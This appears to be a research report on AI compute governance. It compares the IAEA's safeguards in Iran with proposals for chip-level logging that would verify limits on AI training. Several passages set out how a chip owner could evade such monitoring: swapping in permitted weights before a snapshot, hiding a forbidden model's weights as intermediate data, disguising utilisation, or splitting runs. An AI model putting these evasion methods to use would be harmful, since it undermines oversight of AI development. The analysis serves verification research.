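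In 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which restricted Iran's enrichment and gave the IAEA broader monitoring rights than an ordinary safeguards agreement. For example, the agency could monitor the manufacture of rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges) and bellows (the flexible joints that some designs need). A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so counting the parts Iran made would help the IAEA notice if some went missing.

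The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began abandoning its commitments the following year. On 15 February 2021, Iran announced that it would stop the additional monitoring on 23 February. Grossi and Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, reached a temporary understanding on 21 February. For up to three months, the IAEA's instruments would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran and the agency would not see them.

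*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), an IAEA report dated 7 September, describes how the arrangement soon began to fail. On 24 May the two sides extended it by a month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding, but that it would keep the recordings for up to a month rather than erase them. Grossi replied that the agency needed all the data to re-establish continuity of knowledge. After 24 June he had only informal indications that the instruments were still running.

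On 23 June, apparent sabotage damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there, and inspectors did not see them until 4 September. One camera was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and put the media under IAEA seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

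The other instruments in Iran were also overdue for service. The IAEA requires equipment that does not regularly transmit data to its Vienna headquarters to be serviced at least every three months. That deadline passed around 24 August without the IAEA getting access. By 7 September the agency could not say whether its cameras elsewhere were working, and reported that its confidence in the record had fallen significantly.

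Grossi reached a new agreement in Tehran on 12 September. Inspectors could service the equipment and insert new memory cards, but the used cards would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and the Iranian atomic energy organisation (IAEA, 2021). With two seals, neither side could open the cards without the other finding out. *Iran to allow new memory cards in UN's nuclear site cameras* (Karimi and Gambrell, 2021) reported that the agency would see the contents if the parties revived the 2015 deal. Iran could therefore offer the recordings in negotiations. Grossi called the agreement a stopgap (UN News, *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*).

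From 20 to 22 September, inspectors serviced equipment everywhere except at Karaj. On 26 September, Iran refused to let them into the Karaj workshop, according to the IAEA's report of that day. They could not confirm that production there was still stopped. RNZ (2021) quoted Iran as saying that Karaj was still under criminal and security investigation, and that the September text referred to "identified equipment" specifically to exclude Karaj.

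The matter was not settled until 15 December. Unusually, the agreement required that Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera, with IAEA inspectors present, before the new cameras were installed, according to the IAEA's report. A host country may suspect that a foreign camera does more than its owner admits, but opening an installed camera would break its seal. Inspecting a sample lets the host look inside while the installed camera stays sealed, provided that the host believes the two are identical.

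*Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reported that the IAEA was to install four new cameras by the end of the year. The agency would still not see their recordings, so The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* called the agreement only a partial solution.

In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency therefore lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water (used in some reactors) and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that this continuity cannot be restored.

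If Iran handed over all sixteen months of stored recordings with the seals on every card intact, the IAEA could count the rotors its cameras had filmed up to June 2022, but not any that Karaj may have made while it had no cameras. It still would not know how many rotors Iran had made since then or where the earlier ones had gone. The recordings would reduce the uncertainty but could not give the agency a current inventory.

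### After the strikes of 2025

Iran still allowed ordinary safeguards on its uranium. Inspectors visited the enrichment plants and measured their output, and in early June 2025 the IAEA had a fairly exact account of the stockpile. Israel attacked several nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

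In September 2025 the IAEA listed when it had last verified each part of the programme. The dates show that it lost access in stages:

| What the IAEA verified | Last date |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production plant | February 2021 |
| Online enrichment monitor | June 2022 |
| Uranium stocks and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
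| Enrichment plant at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

The agency's final estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that amount. The 60 per cent material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

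The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge over this uranium. In its 2025 report, the agency says that the centrifuge record cannot be restored, but that the loss over the uranium urgently needs to be addressed. If inspectors found the cylinders, they could weigh and measure them again and compare the total with the estimate for June 2025. Bombing will have made this harder, since any missing uranium could be under rubble or have been taken away.

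The IAEA regained some access for a few months. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and inspectors visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA once more stopped its work there.

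According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), the agency could no longer verify the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. The agency had lacked access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. It also did not know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was. Iran had announced the plant on 12 June 2025, but the attacks began on the day inspectors were due to examine it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) called the loss of monitoring near-total.

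The IAEA was using commercial satellite images in place of its own instruments. In early 2026 the images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but the agency could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

Little had changed by 13 November 2026, when Grossi issued another report. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September and no other facility. He wrote that the agency could not confirm that all declared material remained in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, stressed that this does not prove any material was diverted. That is correct, but safeguards exist so that the agency can confirm peaceful use, and it cannot do that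 when data are missing.

Iran justified keeping inspectors out by telling the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, and the agency cannot tell from outside whether it wants one.

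### Intact but out of reach

Iran was able to keep the IAEA from using its recordings simply by keeping the memory cards that inspectors replaced in September 2021. It did not have to forge a picture or break a seal. The cards may have been sound, and if the seals held and the data passed their checks, the IAEA could have trusted every picture. Yet four years later, the agency still gave February 2021 as the last date on which it had verified centrifuge manufacture.

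Seals and signatures let a verifier check whether a record is intact, but access to the record depends on where it is stored and whether the owner continues to consent. If a log were stored in the memory of an AI chip on its owner's premises, the owner could withhold it, as Iran did with the memory cards, however well the chip protected it.

If the workshop cameras had sent their pictures to Vienna every day, the IAEA would have held everything recorded up to the day Iran disconnected them, and Iran could have bargained only over what came after. But transmission also needs the state's agreement, and a state that fears attack has more reason to refuse than a commercial operator does.

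Iran's conduct also doesn't fit Shavit's assumption about AI developers, that a prover will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Iran refused openly. The IAEA could then only report what it could not verify and leave the response to governments. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The referral came more than five and a half years after Iran began withholding the recordings.

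## How much did the early chip-logging proposals take from nuclear safeguards?

The early chip-logging proposals did not trace the idea to safeguards cameras, although a chip that logs its own work resembles one. Both make a record while the inspector is away, in a building that belongs to the party under inspection. Shavit modelled the inspectorate on the IAEA but took the method for interpreting the logs from machine-learning research. Baker did study safeguards cameras, and suggested putting real ones in data centres.

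### From secure hardware to logging chips

The idea developed over about three years. In April 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which collects ways for AI developers to back up claims about their work. Its hardware chapter covers secure chips and accounting for computing power. A secure chip could turn a promise about privacy into a design feature that outsiders can examine. Brundage and colleagues also thought that the distribution of computing power could affect who can check a developer's claims. A checker might need less computing power than the developer, since running a model takes less than training it.

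*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) went further and described a recording device. It considered rules for weapons such as armed drones, for example that only a human may decide to fire. An inspector would examine the part of the drone that releases the weapon, to confirm that no AI could send instructions to that part. Because the owner could change the software after the inspection, the inspector would also keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. Alternatively, a "hashing device" in the drone could hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. A second device would pick up the electromagnetic radiation that a computer emits and report any pattern that was absent at the inspection. Research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested a nearly identical method and detected malicious software more than 99 per cent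 of the time.

These devices would keep an inspection result valid after the inspector had left, which is also the purpose of continuity of knowledge. Like a seal, the hash shows whether the code has changed since the inspection, but not what the drone has been doing. That suits a weapon whose code should stay the same, but it would be of little use on a cluster that trains AI models, where the weights change at every step and developers have good reasons to change the code. Mittelsteadt does not compare the device to a seal or a camera, and does not mention the IAEA. He takes his standard for effective verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

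Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth drew on the history of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the think tank CNAS, they pointed out that states most need agreements when intense competition or war makes trust hardest. They also described a trade-off in monitoring, because the openness that reassures a rival can weaken a state's own security. In a May 2023 journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that states could ban some military uses of AI if they agreed clearly on which ones and could verify compliance, although verification is hard for any capability that depends on software.

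Shavit's March 2023 design for verifying the training of large models has three parts. Firmware on each chip would occasionally copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of them. The chip's owner would keep a training transcript, consisting of the code, settings, ordered data and saved checkpoints needed to partly repeat a run. The owner would have to show that this transcript leads to the weights the chip had logged. An international consortium would track advanced chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors could examine a random sample and be confident that no large stock was untracked.

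This log would show what a chip had been doing, which makes it more like a camera than a seal. Shavit cites Mittelsteadt only as one of several authors who had discussed whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable. Both men thank Brundage in their acknowledgements, so the idea of logging hashes may have been passed on in conversation, though nothing in the published texts shows that it was.

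Baker's report followed in April 2023. Scharre and Lamberth, among others, had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at how inspectors had verified the agreements.

### What Shavit took from the IAEA

Shavit brings in the IAEA to answer an obvious objection. If permitted and forbidden training use the same hardware, how could any inspector tell them apart? He replies that governments had faced a similar problem with centrifuges, and had dealt with it through a treaty and an inspectorate. Other parts of the design have other precedents:

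| Part of the design | Precedent that Shavit cites |
|---|---|
| Separating permitted from forbidden uses of the same equipment | The IAEA and the non-proliferation treaty |
| Number of inspectors | The IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021 |
| One body that inspects on behalf of many governments | The IAEA |
| Secret tests for false training transcripts | The IAEA's undisclosed detection methods |
| Search for hidden data centres | The IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear facilities |
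| Video monitoring of key machines in chip factories | Oversight of nuclear fuel production, through Baker |
| Firmware that enforces a rule on a chip | Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining |
| Treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt | Financial audits |
| Matching a snapshot to a training run | Proof-of-learning research |
| Copying the weights from a chip's memory | None |

Some of these precedents support the chip-logging proposals more than others. The staffing comparison, for example, concerns only cost. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could check enough of the world's chips to catch training runs of around 10²⁵ operations. If he is right, governments could afford the staff, but the inspectors would still need logs they could trust and interpret.

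Borrowing the idea of secret detection methods from nuclear safeguards would affect how well the system worked. An owner would have to commit to a training transcript before knowing how the verifier would test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers could build up a private collection of tests, so that an owner who cheated could never be sure of passing. He needs secret tests because he has no test that he can prove reliable. They might be hard to arrange between rival states, because a government may not want a rival's secret program running on its confidential data, even on a computer that both sides have agreed to trust.

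Shavit also accepts one of the IAEA's main limitations, since his system would require the owner's continuous participation and consent. He presents this as an advantage because it respects national sovereignty, as nuclear agreements do. He expects a refusal to count against the owner, but the IAEA's experience is less encouraging. According to Baker, the agency can in theory report a state merely because it cannot verify compliance, but in practice it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. Iran withheld its camera recordings for more than five years before the agency's board referred it to the Security Council.

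The last row of the table matters most for the question of influence. Shavit derives the weight snapshot from the way training works. The data and settings of a run almost completely determine the weights in a chip's memory at any moment, so a copy of them can serve as a fingerprint of the run. The chip has to take the snapshot at a random moment because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights first. IAEA cameras, by contrast, take pictures at set intervals or when something triggers them.

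Shavit says his method for checking the fingerprint draws heavily on proof-of-learning, which lets developers show that they trained a model themselves. His nuclear references include a paper on how the IAEA detects undeclared activity and an article about an inspector's working day. Judging by their titles, none of these references is about surveillance equipment.

Shavit knew of Baker's nuclear study before it came out, and it may have influenced him in ways he did not cite. But the resemblance could have arisen without direct influence. Anyone who has to check past conduct and does not trust the party that was present is likely to choose a protected record and a later inspection of samples. Financial auditors work in much the same way.

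### Cameras pointed at chips

Baker gives two reasons why the IAEA uses seals and cameras (containment and surveillance). They provide evidence from places that inspectors cannot easily enter, for instance because of radiation, and they save money by letting inspectors visit stored material less often.

The chip log appears much later in the report, in one sentence. Baker gives "a tamper-evident log of chip activity" as an example of a mechanism that would help with verification, and refers readers to Shavit for a technical design. He does not connect the log with the earlier passage on cameras. Mittelsteadt and Shavit, the other two early authors who describe a log or a hashing device, don't compare it to cameras either.

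Baker borrows from safeguards much more directly in an appendix on keeping track of chips. He imagines an agreement under which states declare every advanced AI chip and where it is, and then works out how inspectors could check the declarations with methods that have nuclear counterparts:

- cameras in data centres and storage sites, and during transport, to reveal theft or tampering
- inspections in which the operator must produce a random selection of chips by serial number
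- instruments on chip-making machines, to detect production that the factory does not declare
- monitors at factory gates, like those that the United States and the Soviet Union posted at missile plants

Baker even adapts the mailbox method from nuclear safeguards. Data centres and storage sites might have to hold each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the chip an inspector wanted to see. Baker does not recommend this system as a policy. He chose methods with a nuclear history because that history gives some evidence of what governments will accept.

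All these methods treat a chip like a cylinder of uranium, as an object to count, locate and protect. They could show that an approved chip was still in its rack and that nobody had opened it. But a camera in a data centre cannot show what the chip is computing, so that evidence has to come from the log.

In one nuclear case, the monitored machine did report on itself, although Baker does not link it to chip logs. A missile on a test flight transmits measurements of its own performance. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned encrypting, jamming or otherwise hiding these signals, with up to 11 exceptions a year. Each country could also track the other's tests with its own radar. In one respect this is a closer precedent for a chip log than a camera is, because the data came from inside the machine and described what it was doing. But the treaty required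 the data to be open. A developer whose most valuable secret is the weights could not agree to that, and a verifier has no equivalent of radar for observing a training run from outside.

Shavit's paper and Baker's report, both from 2023, rely on each other for the parts outside their own subjects, so they should not count as independent findings that the whole system could work. Shavit cites Baker's report, then forthcoming, for the claims that governments could monitor chip factories and might find data centres by other signals. Baker cites Shavit's paper under an earlier title, *Verifying Agreements on Large-Scale ML Training via Compute Monitoring*, and thanks him for shaping his thinking on hardware. Shavit is also Baker's main source for the claim that verification through chips may be technically feasible.

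### Where Baker thinks the comparison fails

Baker lists four major differences between the nuclear case and AI. Three make verification harder. The other makes it easier, because a few firms and factories control the supply of advanced chips, whereas uranium and nuclear facilities are more widely spread.

Governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative in 2023. States may therefore accept less cost and intrusion to verify AI agreements. Baker thought this difference might shrink as the risks from AI became more pressing.

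Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can find some distance away. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so inspectors would have to rely much more on a chip's log than the IAEA relies on a camera in a uranium store, where inspectors can usually measure the material again.

Nuclear inspectors have never had to find out what a facility's software did, and of the differences between nuclear and AI verification, this one bears most directly on chip logging. Verifying an AI agreement may require inspectors to detect violations from limited access to code, chips or models, and Baker finds no obvious nuclear precedent for this. The IAEA can check the firmware in its own instruments because it knows exactly what that firmware should be. AI developers write new code all the time, so an inspector would have to judge whether a program nobody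 outside the company had seen was permitted.

Baker also leaves open whether the number of inspections would stay affordable and whether inspectors could reach a conclusion without learning valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors generally can, since they verify centrifuge plants and missiles without seeing much of the research behind them.

### Would preparation be enough?

Baker nevertheless keeps the comparison. He argues that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems to ones governments have handled before. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips while protecting secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with rules that let them expand it quickly once they had the political will. He counts a problem as manageable if governments adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as difficult,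 and the system worked.

The nuclear history is good evidence about the political obstacles. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their technical details. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are. Baker also estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be roughly similar to the IAEA's or lower.

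The history also supports starting small. At first, IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they spread to all of a state's declared facilities, and in the 1990s the agency began to look for undeclared ones. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would once have seen unannounced inspections as an inadmissible violation of their sovereignty.

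Safeguards can take a long time to strengthen. Governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers only after Iraq had come close to a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Baker thinks the earlier negotiators relied on fragile assumptions, such as that intelligence services would find any secret plant. Shavit's design also depends on an assumption that could fail, that the most advanced models will keep needing large numbers of specialised chips. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about this.

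Baker's reply is weaker on software. The first preparation is to invent a private, secure and affordable way to check what chips have done. Nuclear history has no precedent for this, so past treaties cannot show whether anyone will succeed. Baker anticipates a version of this objection and answers that the technical problems are mostly about how to verify privately and efficiently, not whether verification is possible.

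Shavit's paper suggests that even a verifier with every file and unlimited computing power could not repeat a training run exactly, because small hardware variations make two runs diverge. An owner might also be able to construct a false transcript that leads to the logged weights. Shavit considered this problem, which is separate from privacy, unsolved. Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism" and the preparations "tall orders". That assessment is fair for the political side of his argument, but for the technical side it depends on research that nobody had yet done.

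A later paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also looks at agreements outside the nuclear field, where the record is less encouraging. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and used chemical weapons anyway, and the convention's members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on states' commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, and has no central inspectorate. Baker had good reason to study nuclear agreements, since they account for most of the world's experience with verification. But successes in the best-developed field are weak evidence of how often governments manage to build such a system at all.

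Interest in using chips for verification has continued. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do, whether by controlling the movement of hardware or by changing its design. Its first argument, that advanced AI depends on computing power, is about AI itself and does not rely on the example of nuclear safeguards.

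An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, raises a more serious challenge to Baker's method. It argues that the familiar problems of verification interact in AI, so solving one can make another worse. Evidence that gives the verifier more confidence may also reveal more secrets, but hiding those secrets leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then use that doubt to demand still more evidence.

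Protecting secrecy in chip logs makes verification harder. A hash keeps the weights secret, but an inspector can't use it until the owner supplies a matching transcript, and checking that transcript in private requires a computer that both sides trust. Baker considers secrecy, cost and legal obstacles separately, and finds a nuclear system that handled each. The IAEA had to handle all three together, so the interaction between them is not new. It is likely to be stronger in AI, because the file an inspector needs as evidence is often the one a developer wants to keep secret.

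The essay in War on the Rocks also discusses an agreement that would need less verification. Rival states could warn each other of important advances instead of capping what their AI systems can do. Each could continue to develop AI without having to prove that it had stayed below a limit. According to the essay, such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

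## What would a chip record, and where would the record be stored?

Shavit's design puts a full copy of the weight shard in the owner's storage and a hash of that copy, typically 32 bytes long, somewhere the owner cannot alter the hash. The hash authenticates the copy, which serves as the evidence.

### One snapshot, step by step

AI chips sit in servers beside an ordinary processor, called the host, that manages them. At every tick of its clock, a chip would have a tiny chance of taking a snapshot. When one came up:

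1. The firmware would interrupt the running program and briefly freeze the chip.
2. The chip would send a copy of its weight shard to the host, which would save it in the owner's long-term storage.
3. The firmware would compute a hash of the same regions of memory.
4. The firmware would either write the hash into permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.
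5. The chip would resume work. If it had sent the hash to a server, it would first have to wait for an acknowledgement.

The owner has to keep the full copy because repeating the training would give slightly different weights, which would not match the hash. For the same reason, the verifier needs a looser test than an exact match of whether the claimed training run could have produced the saved copy.

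If a chip took its snapshots at noon every tenth day, an owner training a forbidden model could move its weights to the host shortly before noon and load those of a permitted model. Swapping 80 gigabytes out and back takes a few seconds, so the deception would barely interrupt training. If the chip instead chose one random moment in each ten-day period, the owner could train freely from the snapshot until the period ended. In Shavit's design, the chance of a snapshot is the same at every moment, so a chip that has just taken one is as likely as any other to take another in the next hour.

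His worked examples use an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. Over 30 days, a chip would take three on average, but about 5 per cent of chips would take none. A large training run such as Chinchilla's, which would need 6,670 days of H100 time, would still produce about 670 snapshots, whether the owner used many chips for a few days or fewer chips for months.

### On the chip or on a server

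The hashes would take up very little memory on the chip, about 1.2 kilobytes a year at 36 or 37 snapshots. Each entry would also need a time or running number and perhaps a signature, but a year's log would still be smaller than a short email. In 1998 the IAEA asked for electronic seals with room for 1,000 events, enough for 27 years of entries at this rate.

Shavit recommends on-chip storage for data centres with no connection to outside networks. Like an electronic seal, the chip would keep its log until an inspector read it, so the log would be lost if the chip disappeared before then.

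The server option resembles the IAEA's remote data transmission, but Shavit's chip would stay frozen until the server replied. A safeguards camera that loses its connection to Vienna can keep storing pictures, and the plant keeps running. Freezing the chip would prevent an owner from escaping logging by cutting the cable, but it would also mean that a fault at the verifier's end could stop a law-abiding data centre.

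Some governments may not accept a chip that stops working when a server stops responding. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that many states would reject a remote power to disable their chips, because whoever held it would have a political weapon. Control of the server comes close to such a power, even if nobody intends to use it that way.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later report by Baker and four co-authors, describes a looser arrangement. Chips would periodically share signed records of their work and would lose some functions only if no confirmation arrived within an expected time, so a short outage would do no harm.

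The same report describes a way to keep records in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would send each chip a password at startup, and the chip would store it in this memory. If the chip could still return the password at the inspection, it would not have lost power, so its records should be complete too.

A server would give the verifier less information than a remote camera gives the IAEA. Inspectors in Vienna can look at a picture as soon as they receive it. The verifier would receive only a hash of each snapshot, so if the owner withheld the snapshot itself, the verifier would have proof that it existed but couldn't see what it contained.

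### Storage and delay

Shavit warns that snapshots will slow training and should be taken as rarely as possible, but he does not calculate the total overhead. This report's calculations apply his rate of 0.1 snapshots a day to a single training job on 100,000 chips, and assume that firmware copies the whole memory and that the hardware reaches its nominal speed.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 192 for the newer B200, which data centres were using in 2026. Both chips can send about 64 gigabytes a second to the host over a standard connection. They read their own memory much faster, at about 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 8 for the B200.

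| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from one chip in 30 days | 240 GB | 576 GB |
| Copies from 100,000 chips in 30 days | 24 PB | 58 PB |
| Pause to copy the memory to the host | 1.25 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Training time lost to copying | 14% | 35% |
| Pause to read the memory once, for hashing | 24 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Training time lost to hashing | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The losses are large because the chips in a training job work in step, so one frozen chip can hold up all the others. With 100,000 chips, there are 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. The share of time lost is:

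chips × snapshots per chip per day × length of pause in seconds ÷ 86,400

For H100s that copy their whole memory, the pauses add up to 12,500 seconds a day, or about three and a half hours. A job on 1,000 chips would lose only two minutes a day. The design therefore delays the very large runs it is meant to catch much more than it delays small ones.

Copying the B200's memory to the host takes longer than copying the H100's, because the B200 has more memory and the standard link is no faster. Some newer systems have a much faster link, and one ten times as fast would cut the B200's loss to 3.5 per cent.

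Hashing takes at least as long as reading the memory, and may take longer because the chip also has to calculate the hash. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing how companies adapt and run their models, says that hashing large arrays of numbers in sequence would slow training significantly. Its system splits each array into chunks, hashes the chunks at the same time on the AI chip, and then hashes the list of results. Changing one number changes the hash of its chunk, and therefore the final hash.

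Shavit also expects hashing to add little overhead only if the firmware can use the chip's main processor. Hashing needs some working memory too, and a chip in the middle of a training run may have little to spare. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats memory capacity as a fundamental constraint.

If the chip sends the hash to a server, waiting for the reply could take longer than computing the hash. A round trip of a tenth of a second would slow the 100,000-chip job by another 1.2 per cent. If the server failed, the whole job would probably stop within seconds, as soon as the next chip took a snapshot and waited for a reply.

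One way to reduce the lost time is to freeze all the chips together, at a single random moment. The job would then lose 1.25 seconds once every ten days instead of once every 8.6 seconds. Shavit considers a central server that would trigger such snapshots, but its signal would have to pass through the owner's network, and the owner might swap the weights before passing the signal on.

The other option is to copy only the weights. During training, a chip's memory also holds gradients, intermediate results and other working data. If weights took up an eighth of an H100's memory, copying them would take 1.8 per cent of the job's time, and 30 days of copies would need 3 petabytes of storage instead of 24. But the firmware would have to identify which part of the memory holds the weights.

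### Finding the weights

Different training programs put the weights in different parts of memory. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for authenticating models as they run, explains that each array of weights occupies a continuous block, but the blocks for different layers can be scattered across memory.

Shavit suggests the owner could declare which regions held the weights. The chip would log those regions and a copy of the compiled program, the version of the code that the chip runs. Later, a verifier would match the compiled program to the owner's source code and work out where the program must have put the weights. Changes to PyTorch, a standard set of tools for writing training code, might make this check easier. But developers may refuse to show anyone their source code, so the check might also have to run on a computer that both sides trust.

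A stricter version would run the check before training. A server that the verifier trusts would confirm where a program stores its weights and sign the program, and the chip would run only signed programs. Shavit calls this more invasive. It would also involve the verifier in everyday engineering, since researchers change their code constantly and would need a new signature each time.

An owner could try to defeat both methods by disguising the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verifier cannot assume that the data entering a cluster is the training data and the data leaving it is the trained model, because an owner could encode the real data and model in files that look harmless. An owner could do the same inside a chip's memory by keeping a permitted model in the declared region and the forbidden one elsewhere, labelled as intermediate results.

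Copying the whole memory would capture both models. The search for the weights could then wait until the inspection, when there is more time, but the copy would require the full amount of storage and cause the full delay.

### Chips that do other work

AI chips also work well for climate modelling and other scientific computing. A snapshot of a climate model contains no neural network, and the scientists running it have no training transcript to show an inspector. Shavit would like to exempt such work, along with teaching and small research projects for which the paperwork would be disproportionate. But he knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a neural network.

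Until someone finds one, he accepts that some chips must run without the logging firmware. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner agreed to have monitored. If the owner of 100,000 H100s exempted a tenth of them for scientific work, those 10,000 chips could still train Chinchilla in about 16 hours.

Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they could not work together on a large model. However, inspectors would then need a way to confirm how the owner had wired them. Alternatively, every chip could log its memory and code, and inspectors could identify afterwards which snapshots came from training.

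Sorting may be easiest for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The weights stay the same, so an inspector can compare a snapshot of them with the model the owner claims to have been running.

Checking inference may not require a stored copy of the memory. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce inference on Nvidia hardware bit for bit. The owner must record details such as the chip model and the exact weights, and the program must avoid one class of operation whose result can depend on timing. A hash of a single array from late in the calculation can then be used to check everything before it. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares hashes.

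This method could account for the chips that serve a company's customers, but not for chips that run climate models. To use it for training, someone would have to show separately that two training runs can match exactly.

### Workload summaries

A workload summary would record how a chip behaved without copying the weights. It is smaller than a snapshot, does not require the chip to freeze, and reveals much less about the model. It also answers fewer questions:

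| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | The most computation the chip could have contributed to any run | Gives no indication of what the operations were for |
| Utilisation and power | How hard the chip worked from one moment to the next | An owner can slow training down to look like other work |
| Traffic between chips | Whether chips exchanged as much data as large training runs usually need | Newer training methods exchange less |
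| Hash of the code | Whether the chip ran an approved program | Says nothing about the data, and changes with every edit |

An operation count is most useful when the rule limits total computation. A verifier can then rule out a forbidden training run by showing that too few operations were left over for one, which specialists call compute accounting. For example, a thousand H100s can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If a verifier can confirm that 2.2 × 10²⁴ of them went into permitted work, the remaining 0.4 × 10²⁴ are too few to have trained Chinchilla, which took 0.58 × 10²⁴.

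Even an honest developer's accounts could show a large gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the chips. A dishonest developer could blame repeated calculations for a gap caused by a hidden run. Any threshold also has to allow for the possibility that an owner splits one run into several that look unrelated.

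Heavy traffic between chips is a promising sign of large-scale training. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange gradients, while groups of chips doing inference for different users need to exchange little more than text. Scher and Thiergart rate measuring this traffic as one of the more feasible ways to distinguish training from inference, but warn that new methods of distributed training may defeat it. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

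Utilisation is easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart guess that an owner could disguise training by spending perhaps 20 per cent more on it, which a government would probably do.

A code hash could support a list of approved programs. An authority might certify the exact code for running one model on one type of server, and chips would run nothing else. This would suit a company that serves the same model for months. For research, the authority would again have to approve every change to the code. A training program also has the same hash whether its data are harmless or full of code for breaking into computers.

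Even a perfect summary would not let a verifier check most of the rules on Shavit's list. It could show that a chip had been training and roughly how much, which is enough to check a limit on computation. A verifier would still need the weights and the transcript to find out what data a model had learned from or whether it had dangerous abilities.

### Can summaries reveal hidden training?

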